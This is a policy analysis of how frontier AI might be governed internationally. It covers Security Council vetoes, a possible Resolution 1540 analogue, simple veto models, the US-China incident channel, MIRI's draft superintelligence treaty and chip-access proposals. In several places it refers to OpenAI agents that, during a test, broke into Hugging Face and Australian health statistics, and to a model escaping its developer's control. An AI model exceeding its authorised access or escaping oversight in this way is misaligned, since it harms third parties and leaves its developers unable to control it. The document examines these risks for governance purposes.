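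China and the United States cast all three of these vetoes, so a body limited to the two AI powers could have the same problem. Of the other three permanent members, Russia is now the most likely to cast a veto. The Korea Times (2024) reports that Russia's growing animosity towards the West since the start of the Ukraine war has made it hard to reach consensus even on matters of longstanding agreement. Britain and France last cast vetoes in December 1989, when they and the United States defeated a resolution on the American invasion of Panama. They may have threatened vetoes in private since then, but neither has an obvious quarrel to pursue through AI.

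### Shielding the states that most need restraint

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from nuclear inspections, warns that states with Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. It recommends that AI governance include a mechanism to prevent this. For frontier AI, this is the most serious objection to the veto, because the United States and China, where most leading developers work, can each block any Council order to restrain those developers.

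It is hard to see how a body without vetoes could bind powerful states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty written from scratch, still requires consensus for most important decisions of its governing council and lets each member veto the technical body's decisions. It predicts that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. The United States would probably stay out of a body that could outvote it on its own AI companies, just as the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over atomic energy in 1946. If the United States joined and then ignored an order, nobody could force it to comply.

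Chapter VI of the Charter offers a partial way around the veto, because a party to a dispute must abstain from votes under that chapter. If Australia held the United States responsible for the OpenAI agent that got into Australian health statistics, it could ask the Council to investigate, and in theory the United States would have to abstain. Germany suggested in June 2024 that the Council investigate cyber conflicts, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). In practice, permanent members have mostly avoided the duty to abstain for decades, often by calling a dispute a "situation". Even if the Council did investigate, it could only make recommendations under Chapter VI.

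### Absent suppliers and a membership from 1945

A plan to limit compute would depend on the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which has a permanent seat. But the Council can bind the Netherlands and South Korea even when they are not on it, and both have served elected terms. Taiwan is a gap that no Council vote can fill, because China would veto admitting it to the UN.

A country's absence from the Council makes it harder to get that country's information and willing cooperation, but has less effect on the Council's legal authority. Dutch and South Korean officials have information about chip supply that the Council would need, and they would have more reason to share it if they had helped write the rules.

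The Stimson Center finds it ironic that AI has come before a Council whose permanent membership "still reflects the geopolitical realities of 1945". In the September 2025 debate, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria feared that Africa would become a "lab rat" for new technology. States with these worries have little reason to trust rules that any of the five permanent members can block.

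But it might trust a body chosen by AI capability even less. Such a body would replace the victors of the Second World War with the states that lead in AI, and would still exclude Guyana, Somalia and Algeria. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of security agreements, finds that they often reserve some seats for powerful or technologically advanced states and others for regions, and suggests that a broad AI agreement could do the same. That would improve representation but leave open who could block a decision.

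### Orders that bind every state

The main argument for the Council is that it can impose a duty on all 193 member states in a single vote, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Council first did this on a large scale with Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven, and it set no end date for these duties. It did not define terrorism, which made it easier to adopt and left each government to decide whom to treat as a terrorist.

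The Council also already includes both AI powers. Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that a regulator without frontier AI in its own jurisdiction is always trying to catch up with systems it did not build. He is writing about the European Union, but by the same test the Council looks much better placed, because its members have jurisdiction over nearly every leading developer. Still, the two powers don't necessarily negotiate through the Council. They reached their September 2026 agreement on AI incidents directly and did not need the Council for it.

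Permanent seats also avoid repeated disputes over which states are ahead in AI. The ranking below the top two could change completely by 2031, and a state that expects to lose its seat when it falls behind has little reason to accept lasting obligations. This argument is fairly weak because it would support any fixed list, however badly chosen, but it does count against replacing the five with whichever states lead in 2026.

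Many governments object to the Council making general law at all. Egypt said in the June 2024 debate on cyber threats that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". India made the same complaint about Resolution 1540 twenty years earlier.

### How Resolution 1540 works

Resolution 1540 began with a speech by President George W. Bush to the General Assembly in September 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before showing it to the ten elected members. While they were talking, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004.

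The resolution opens by affirming that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", in the text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces. That is the finding the Council needs before it can use Chapter VII. The resolution then gives every state three duties:

- It must not help non-state actors to get these weapons.
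- It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them, or to help others do so.
- It must control the materials at home, by keeping account of them, guarding them and checking exports.

States report to a committee of all fifteen Council members. The committee can help a government that asks for help, but it has little power over one that does not. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the committee's experts have no mandate to approach a state unprompted, or to tell a state directly how best to carry out the resolution. The resolution provides no sanctions for noncompliance. It calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws, and governments disagree about what those words mean. In 2011, the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide, but the committee never produced one.

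Forty-seven states have submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution. A 2020 survey of the officials responsible for it in 105 countries got 34 replies, and many respondents found the reporting difficult or were unclear about their role. Still, the resolution created duties for states that had never joined the relevant treaties, and model laws have given governments a better shared understanding of what it requires.

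India objected in 2004 that the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring compliance. "But who will monitor the monitors?" its representative asked. The sponsors responded by adding references to working through other international organisations, and the permanent members kept their vetoes over any later enforcement.

### An AI version of Resolution 1540

Morocco suggested in the September 2025 debate that the Council consider a similar approach to AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. A year later, Amodei proposed starting with biological weapons. An AI resolution could build on the Council's 2004 finding. It might require each state to make its developers test whether their most capable models can help with these weapons, fix the problems they find, and protect the models' weights from theft. Governments would then report their actions to a committee.

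Permanent members have more reason to agree on countering threats from non-state actors than on most AI rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), argues that cooperation could begin with these threats, because China, the United States and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal group does. He also thinks that international cooperation needs American support, and that the United States would more readily support a narrow agreement.

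The United States sponsored Resolution 1540, but in 2026 it opposes global governance of AI. However, President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, so he does not seem to object to every international project in this area. A short resolution on terrorists and biological weapons is plausible, but it would be much less so if it also set a common testing standard.

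An effective resolution would be harder to write than one the permanent members would accept, particularly for open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so the resolution would have to require testing before publication, which would burden China most. If it required only "appropriate" testing, Washington and Beijing could each decide that what their companies already do is appropriate.

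It would also cover only misuse. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without the lawful authority of any state. OpenAI was running a lawful test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so duties aimed at such actors would not have covered the company. To prevent loss of control, the Council would need to regulate legitimate companies in the United States and China, and those two governments would have much more reason to refuse.

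### Counting veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains when an extra veto matters. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Adding a veto player can make change harder, but not easier. The effect depends on what the new player wants. If it would accept everything the existing players can agree on, its veto has no effect, which Tsebelis calls absorption.

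Suppose AI rules could be ranked from 0, no international rules, to 10, a licence for every frontier model, and that the world is now at 0. Each government accepts any proposal closer to its own ideal than 0 is. In this invented example, the American ideal is 1, China's is 3, Britain's is 4 and France's is 5. The United States would reject anything stricter than 2, and the other three would accept anything up to 2, so removing the British and French vetoes would change nothing.

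Russia's veto would also be absorbed if its ideal were 2. If its ideal were 0.5, Russia would reject anything stricter than 1, and its veto would halve the range of possible agreements. A veto therefore matters most when its holder wants less regulation than everyone else, and on AI in 2026 that holder may well be the United States.

This version assumes that governments judge a proposal by its content. To include vetoes cast for unrelated reasons, let *a* be the probability that the United States and China would both let a proposal pass, and *q* the probability that any one of the other three permanent members vetoes it for an unrelated reason. If these decisions are independent and the proposal has the nine votes it needs, it passes with probability *a*(1 − *q*)³.

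If *q* = 0.2, again an invented number, each of the three lets the text through with probability 0.8, and all three do so with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, so it may be more realistic to set their *q* to zero and count only Russia.

| Vetoes besides those of the United States and China | Chance of passing if *a* = 0.5 | Chance of passing if *a* = 0.05 |
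| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, France and Russia | 25.6% | 2.6% |
| Russia only | 40% | 4% |
| None | 50% | 5% |

If the two AI powers agree 50% of the time, removing the other three vetoes lets about 24 more texts in every hundred pass. If they agree 5% of the time, it lets two or three more pass. Removing the vetoes roughly doubles the chance of success in both cases, but in the second case the chance is still small. Raising the two powers' rate of agreement from 5% to 50% would help far more, even with all five vetoes in place.

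Counting only Russia's veto, the number of texts lost per hundred is 100 × *a* × *q*, where *a* is the share of texts Washington and Beijing agree on and *q* is the share of those that Russia blocks. At *q* = 0.2, ten texts are lost when *a* is 0.5 and one when *a* is 0.05. If Russia blocked 80% and Washington and Beijing agreed on half, forty would be lost. The extra veto is therefore a serious problem when Washington and Beijing mostly agree and Russia blocks most of what they agree on.

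For an AI inspectorate, *a* is probably closer to 0.05 than to 0.5, given the American position. It could be well above 0.5 for a resolution on terrorists and biological weapons, where Russia's veto could matter. But Russia voted for Resolution 1540, so its *q* may also be lower on that subject.

### Two Russian vetoes in 2024

Russia vetoed two drafts on weapons of mass destruction in the spring of 2024. Each had thirteen votes in favour, with China abstaining. Without Russia's veto, both would have passed unless China had vetoed them instead. China might have done so, because it had objected to parts of both texts and could leave the veto to Russia.

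The first was on North Korea. A panel of eight experts had monitored UN sanctions on the country since 2009, and the Council had to renew its mandate every year. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes a month of bargaining over five American drafts. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them each year. The United States offered a review of the sanctions and made the panel's midterm report confidential, but Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March.

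Five members, including the United States, Britain and France, linked the veto to Russia's alleged purchases of North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. If they were right, Russia was protecting itself and a supplier from scrutiny. Russia argued that the panel no longer did its job and the sanctions were hurting ordinary people. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) calls the veto arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine sanctions that Russia had once supported.

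This fits the worry about unrelated aims fairly well, since the change came from Russia's war and not from the danger of North Korean weapons. But it does not fit a constant *q*. The Council had renewed the panel every year from 2010 to 2023. If Russia's chance of blocking each renewal had been 20%, the panel would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting that long. Russia's willingness to obstruct seems to depend on its relations with the West, so *q* could be low for years and then rise on many subjects at once.

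The sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date, and ending them would have needed a resolution that the United States could veto. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports that the United States said after the vote that it would find another way to monitor them. In October 2024, the United States and ten other countries set up a monitoring team. If the Council had to renew an AI panel every year, each permanent member could veto it at every renewal, whereas a permanent mandate would have to survive only the first vote. At *q* = 0.2 for Russia alone, the annually renewed panel would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five renewals.

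In the second veto, on 24 April, Russia blocked a resolution on nuclear weapons in space. *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2024) explains that the United States had published an intelligence finding in February that Russia was developing such a weapon. If the finding was right, Russia was the state the resolution most needed to restrain, much as the United States or China would be in a resolution on training frontier models. In the model, this veto is closer to a low *a* than to a high *q*.

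Before the main vote, Russia and China proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), Japan replied that nobody could verify the treaty that Russia and China wanted, and that it would not cover anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground. The amendment got seven votes in favour and seven against, with one abstention, leaving it two votes short of passing. *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that a similar Russian draft failed by the same margin in May. Both proposals failed without a veto because they lacked the nine votes that the model takes for granted.

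A third Russian veto that year is a cleaner test because the United States and China both supported the draft. On 18 November 2024, fourteen members voted for a British and Sierra Leonean text on protecting civilians in Sudan. Russia alone voted against it, arguing that protecting civilians was the responsibility of Sudan's government. Russia will therefore sometimes block a text that both AI powers support, and it has made a similar sovereignty argument about AI.

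None of these votes was about AI, so they cannot supply values for *a* or *q*. The model is more useful for ruling out bad arguments. If the United States or China would veto a text, no change to the other three vetoes can save it, whatever *q* is. If both would accept it, whether the other three vetoes would block it depends mainly on Russia's attitude to that text, and diplomats would learn more about this by circulating a draft than by calculating. Even a resolution that passed might be too weak to reduce the risk.

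### Working within the existing Council

Since the permanent members are unlikely to agree on a new body, the NYU Center on International Cooperation argues in *Aware but Unwired* for adapting the tools the Council already has. It identifies five gaps:

1. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
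3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to work out who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

The second and fifth gaps are mostly about wars and peacekeeping, but the other three matter for frontier AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a Council with better access to expertise could have asked more precise questions, though it would still have needed OpenAI's records to learn who was responsible.

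The Council has a useful precedent for addressing the fourth gap. In Resolution 2177 of 2014, it called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although the outbreak involved no attack. The Council could make the same finding about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. But the Council imposed no sanctions over Ebola, and any permanent member could veto a similar finding about AI.

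The Center recommends regular briefings on AI, more attention to it in country reports, and greater use of expert groups to monitor violations. It thinks the Council already has most of the tools it needs but lacks the political will to use them differently. That lack of will is also a problem for the Center's own proposal. One veto was enough to end the North Korea panel, an existing expert group, and a change that needs a new mandate would face the same risk.

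Briefings are safer because no permanent member can veto them. Security Council Report proposes an informal expert group on technology, which interested members could start without a resolution or the agreement of all fifteen Council members. Britain started such a group on protecting civilians in 2009, and Germany and other members started one on climate in 2020. Members use the civilian protection group to prepare for negotiations rather than conduct them, so a group on AI could spread knowledge but could not order anything.

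Informal work can lead to formal decisions, but slowly. Security Council Report offers small arms as a possible model for how the Council takes up cyber threats. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999, imposed arms embargoes in particular conflicts over the following years, and adopted its first general resolution on small arms in 2013.

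## Proposals for a two-power body or a club led by the United States

On 24 September 2026, the day after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council, President Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They agreed this outside the Council, so Britain, France and Russia had no say.

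Some researchers propose a much stronger body built around the United States and China. Others would leave out China and start with the United States and its allies, which would bring Britain and France back in. Neither body would have the Council's power to bind every UN member, so each would need another source of leverage over non-members.

### What the two governments agreed in September

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two sides would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term.

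China announced the same dialogue and channel in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but called the technology AI throughout. The first exchange had already taken place that month, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House promised the next one "by November 2026", and Xinhua said a round would take place in November. The American proposal left out export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), although chip exports are probably the AI issue that most divides the two countries.

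Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that it is also unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The published terms include no inspections and no penalty for failing to report an incident.

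The channel would have done little good when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, because the US government could not have warned Beijing about something OpenAI did not yet know. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have seen a sophisticated attack coming from American machines, and a quick way to ask Washington about it might have prevented a dangerous misreading. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for making such conversations routine before a crisis.

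The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may be as useful for AI as the AI channel, because a military is likely to be the first to respond to an attack it cannot explain.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the preparatory talks. On 10 November, he said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

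Trump and Xi met on 19 November. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held a separate session that month. When a reporter asked in October, China's foreign ministry would not give a date or say who would attend, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

The main reported result is a pledge about military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he also described the pledge more narrowly, as a rule for "major" military operations. The difference matters a lot for drones and missile defence, where AI may make many small decisions quickly. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither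 side has explained how the pledge would work.

China's published account of the meeting does not include the pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but much vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This may be another description of the same pledge, since the phrase appears in neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's account.

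The pledge goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover a company's training or testing of models, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. So the two governments can discuss AI risk while competing hard over chips. A treaty limiting the chips themselves would require far more of both governments.

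### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants the world to stop trying to build superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" more narrowly than Trump does, to mean AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. They expect nobody could control such a system if someone built it soon.

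Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. An executive council would make most of the important decisions by consensus, and a technical body would do the monitoring. The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
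| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Permitted under monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No limit |

There is a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. Companies could keep offering the models they already have.

These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the ceiling is about a twentieth of what a leading model needed then. The limits on chips are just as strict. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors.

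The two numbers are consistent. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so sixteen perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Someone running sixteen chips in a basement would therefore need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations and break the rule.

A ceiling on operations gets weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. In 2024, Epoch's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, which is more than the gap between the ceiling and the compute used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes dangerous training more efficient or violations harder to detect.

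The ban on research would be the hardest part to check. Inspectors can count chips and look at what a data centre is running, but an idea for a better training method can be written on a whiteboard. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers, national intelligence and short-notice inspections, and even together these would probably miss a small group determined to keep a secret.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, coalition members could act against any state, inside or outside the coalition, that was about to build superintelligence. Their measures could range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on the state's chips. The UN Charter would not clearly authorise such a strike without a Security Council vote, unless the members could present it as self-defence. At that critical point, the coalition might therefore need the Council's approval, which any of the five permanent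 members could veto.

MIRI has posted an annotated draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The annotations compare the draft's terms with those of earlier arms-control treaties. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower threshold, with monitoring for anyone who has more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Either threshold would cover universities and mid-sized companies in almost every country, so a treaty led by two states would quickly need help from police and customs officers in nearly all the others.

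Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, goes further and argues that neither power can now accept enforceable terms. Events in November support this, as the United States was trying to widen its lead in chips that same week. A freeze at current levels would suit the United States, because China would have to accept being second for as long as the treaty lasted.

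However, an agreement can be useful even if it can't be enforced. An early warning about an escaped model helps the recipient even if nobody could have punished the sender for delaying it. The Chatham House argument is therefore a strong objection to a ban on training, but a much weaker one to the incident channel.

### A coalition of democracies

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies first gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same offer and stop competing.

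A club led by the United States would not need China's agreement at the start. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could coordinate export controls immediately, and to some extent they already do. A coalition that is well ahead can also use part of its lead to make its models safer. An American lab with a one-year lead could delay a model for six months of testing and still be first, but a three-month lead would be too short for that.

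The plan's stated aim is to use AI for military superiority, which gives China a strong reason to speed up its own development, steal what it can and keep inspectors out. The coalition might then have to hurry to protect its lead, and use up the time it wanted for safety. China may be racing anyway, as Amodei could reply, but it does not have to race at full speed, and the coalition's stated aim would affect how much China is willing to spend.

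Amodei asked the Council in September 2026 for narrow agreements that every country could accept. This is consistent with the essay, since a coalition can negotiate with countries outside it, as NATO members did with the Soviet Union. But the two approaches interfere with each other, because verification would require China to reveal where its chips are while the coalition was trying to cut off its supply of them.

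A coalition of democracies would also have difficulty deciding whether to admit the United Arab Emirates and its Gulf neighbours, which are spending heavily on data centres but are not democracies. Admitting them for their compute would mean it was no longer a coalition of democracies, but excluding them would push some of the world's fastest-growing sites towards Chinese suppliers. The American government has so far chosen partners by their place in the supply chain. Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI, soon included the Emirates and Qatar.

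Allies would also have to trust the United States to share its models. When the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it made no exception for the British or the Japanese. An ally that had given up its own AI projects in return for American models would have suddenly lost access to those two.

### Chips as the price of entry

In *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield describes how access to chips could persuade states to follow rules. National laws would apply to developers above a certain amount of compute. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check and certify these national systems. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states would export advanced chips only to countries with certified systems.

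The bargain resembles the one behind nuclear inspections, which countries accept in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Here, a government would have to regulate data centres before it could get the chips for them. It would not have to be a democracy or friendly to the United States. Because a few companies in a few countries make most of the best chips, those countries could enforce the rule through export controls.

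Belfield also proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Governments would share control with the companies, and only this joint project would carry out the largest training runs. He thinks it would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. That seems right compared with a purely American project, because British and Japanese officials inside the partnership would learn of a reckless decision in time to object. He also hopes the partnership would be non-adversarial, which is harder to believe if China cannot join.

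The Biden administration tried something close to the chips part with its "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced American chips with few restrictions, most other countries could buy limited quantities, and about two dozen, including China and Russia, could buy essentially none. Britain and France were among the eighteen, so the rule split the five permanent members three to two.

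The rule put Poland and Switzerland in the middle group, and both complained. Companies building large data centres in such countries could avoid the limits by meeting American security standards. This is the inducement Belfield describes, except that a single government ran it. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence on whether countries would have changed their laws to get more chips.

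There is some discouraging evidence about China. Bessent said in November that China could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips. He also thought that China was probably many years behind. If both statements are right, China is accepting worse chips now to avoid depending on American ones later. Bessent has an interest in saying that the restrictions work, but if access to chips were enough to bring China into a club, one would expect Chinese buyers to be ordering more of them.

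The inducement should work better on countries that have no chip industry. It will weaken even for them as Huawei produces more chips, though Huawei's small output in 2026 suggests this will take years. Chinese open-weight models weaken it sooner, because a government that only wants to use AI needs far fewer chips than one that wants to train its own models.

### What Chinese officials say about small groups

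In May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the agreement to hold talks by describing China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that need to work together (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The remark suggests China might be open to a two-power body, but when a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said China wants the UN to remain the main channel and is willing to keep talking to the United States as well (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

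China is blunter about groups that exclude it. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries, Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "封闭排他的小圈子" (closed and exclusive small circles), according to China News Service. China is setting up its own AI organisation in Shanghai, which it describes as open to all.

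A more detailed account of China's aims comes from 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). 玉渊谭天, or Yuyuan Tantian, is a commentary account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, and it cites people involved in the negotiations. It lists three tasks:

- Agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- Decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what to do about a side that fails to report.
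- Put the talks in a wider setting, in which China takes full part and more countries are heard.

The second task is surprising because a government that wants consequences for failing to report is asking for more than the September agreement contains, and for something closer to enforceable terms than Chatham House thinks possible. But the commentary is not an official position, and it's easy to ask for strict reporting when the best-known escape was American. Beijing has not said what it would disclose about its own developers.

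Scholars in China take a similar view. Commenting on the leaders' talks in May, Fudan University's centre for global AI governance says the two sides are looking for a "realistic and manageable pathway" to long-term dialogue. It discusses chip controls as part of the same negotiation, while the American proposal in September kept them separate. If China insists on relief from the controls in return for inspections, a two-power treaty would also be a trade deal, on which Congress would have strong views.

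None of these statements suggests that China wants to govern AI jointly with the United States and bypass other countries. China's influence in the UN depends partly on developing countries, which would resent such an arrangement. It therefore has strong reason to accept the benefits of bilateral talks without claiming to be a joint ruler.

### Verification, outsiders and a third AI power

The proposals differ most in what they could check and whom they could compel.

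| Arrangement | Includes both AI powers? | What members could check | Hold over outsiders | If a third state catches up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Yes | Nothing, beyond what each side reports | None | Both would have to agree to admit it |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes | Chips and large training runs, and research much less well | Chip supply, sanctions and, in the last resort, force | It would have to join or face those measures |
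| Coalition of democracies | No | Each other, if the United States opens its labs | Chip supply, and shared benefits for supporters | A friendly democracy could join, and others would become rivals |
| Belfield's chip agreement and partnership | Perhaps the first, not the second | National regulation and chip use | Chip supply | It could be certified, but would still be outside the partnership |

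Two rivals can inspect each other without the UN. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years. Those missiles belonged to governments and had no civilian use, whereas most AI chips belong to companies, which use them to serve customers and would worry about inspectors taking trade secrets back to their own country. Still, the treaty is a better precedent for checking frontier AI than the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, because it subjected the two most powerful states to inspection.

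Outsiders are a bigger problem for AI than they were for missiles, at least under limits as low as MIRI's. To train a model with ten times the permitted computation in three months, a state would need about 3,200 H100s running at the same 40% of top speed. They would cost about $100 million and draw four or five megawatts, about as much as an ordinary industrial building. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about two hundred times as many into China by the end of 2025.

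A training run of that size would still be smaller than GPT-4's, so the danger depends on how much training methods have improved. The problem is easier at the frontier. A state that wanted to match the leading models of 2026 would need a huge site, which satellites can see, and a long series of purchases from suppliers that the United States can pressure. The United States already uses some of this leverage without a club. It claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, and its November restrictions apply to Chinese customers of data centres in other countries.

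The INF Treaty also shows that a limit binding only the two leading states gets harder to keep as a third catches up. China never joined the treaty, and by the 2010s it had built hundreds of missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The United States withdrew in 2019, mainly over alleged Russian violations, but Trump also complained that China was free to build missiles that the United States could not.

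One flaw in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, could join only by promising to disarm, and it has never joined. A body whose founding text named the United States and China as the two AI powers would give latecomers the same choice. If the United Arab Emirates or India reached the frontier in the 2030s, it could accept rules that others had written or develop AI outside them, and by then it might have enough chips to take the second course.

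## Proposals for middle powers, all UN members or an enlarged Council

Most states will never build a frontier model, but many want a say in the rules. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Some governments are organising without the United States and China. Others prefer bodies open to every UN member. An older campaign for more permanent seats on the Security Council also continues.

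### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Council, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal for more control over frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and signatures.

Counts of the signatories differ. The launch list has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, and two Finns, Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo. The list therefore represents 20 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined overnight, or the figure may count the 21 national leaders on the original list, including both Finns.

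Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

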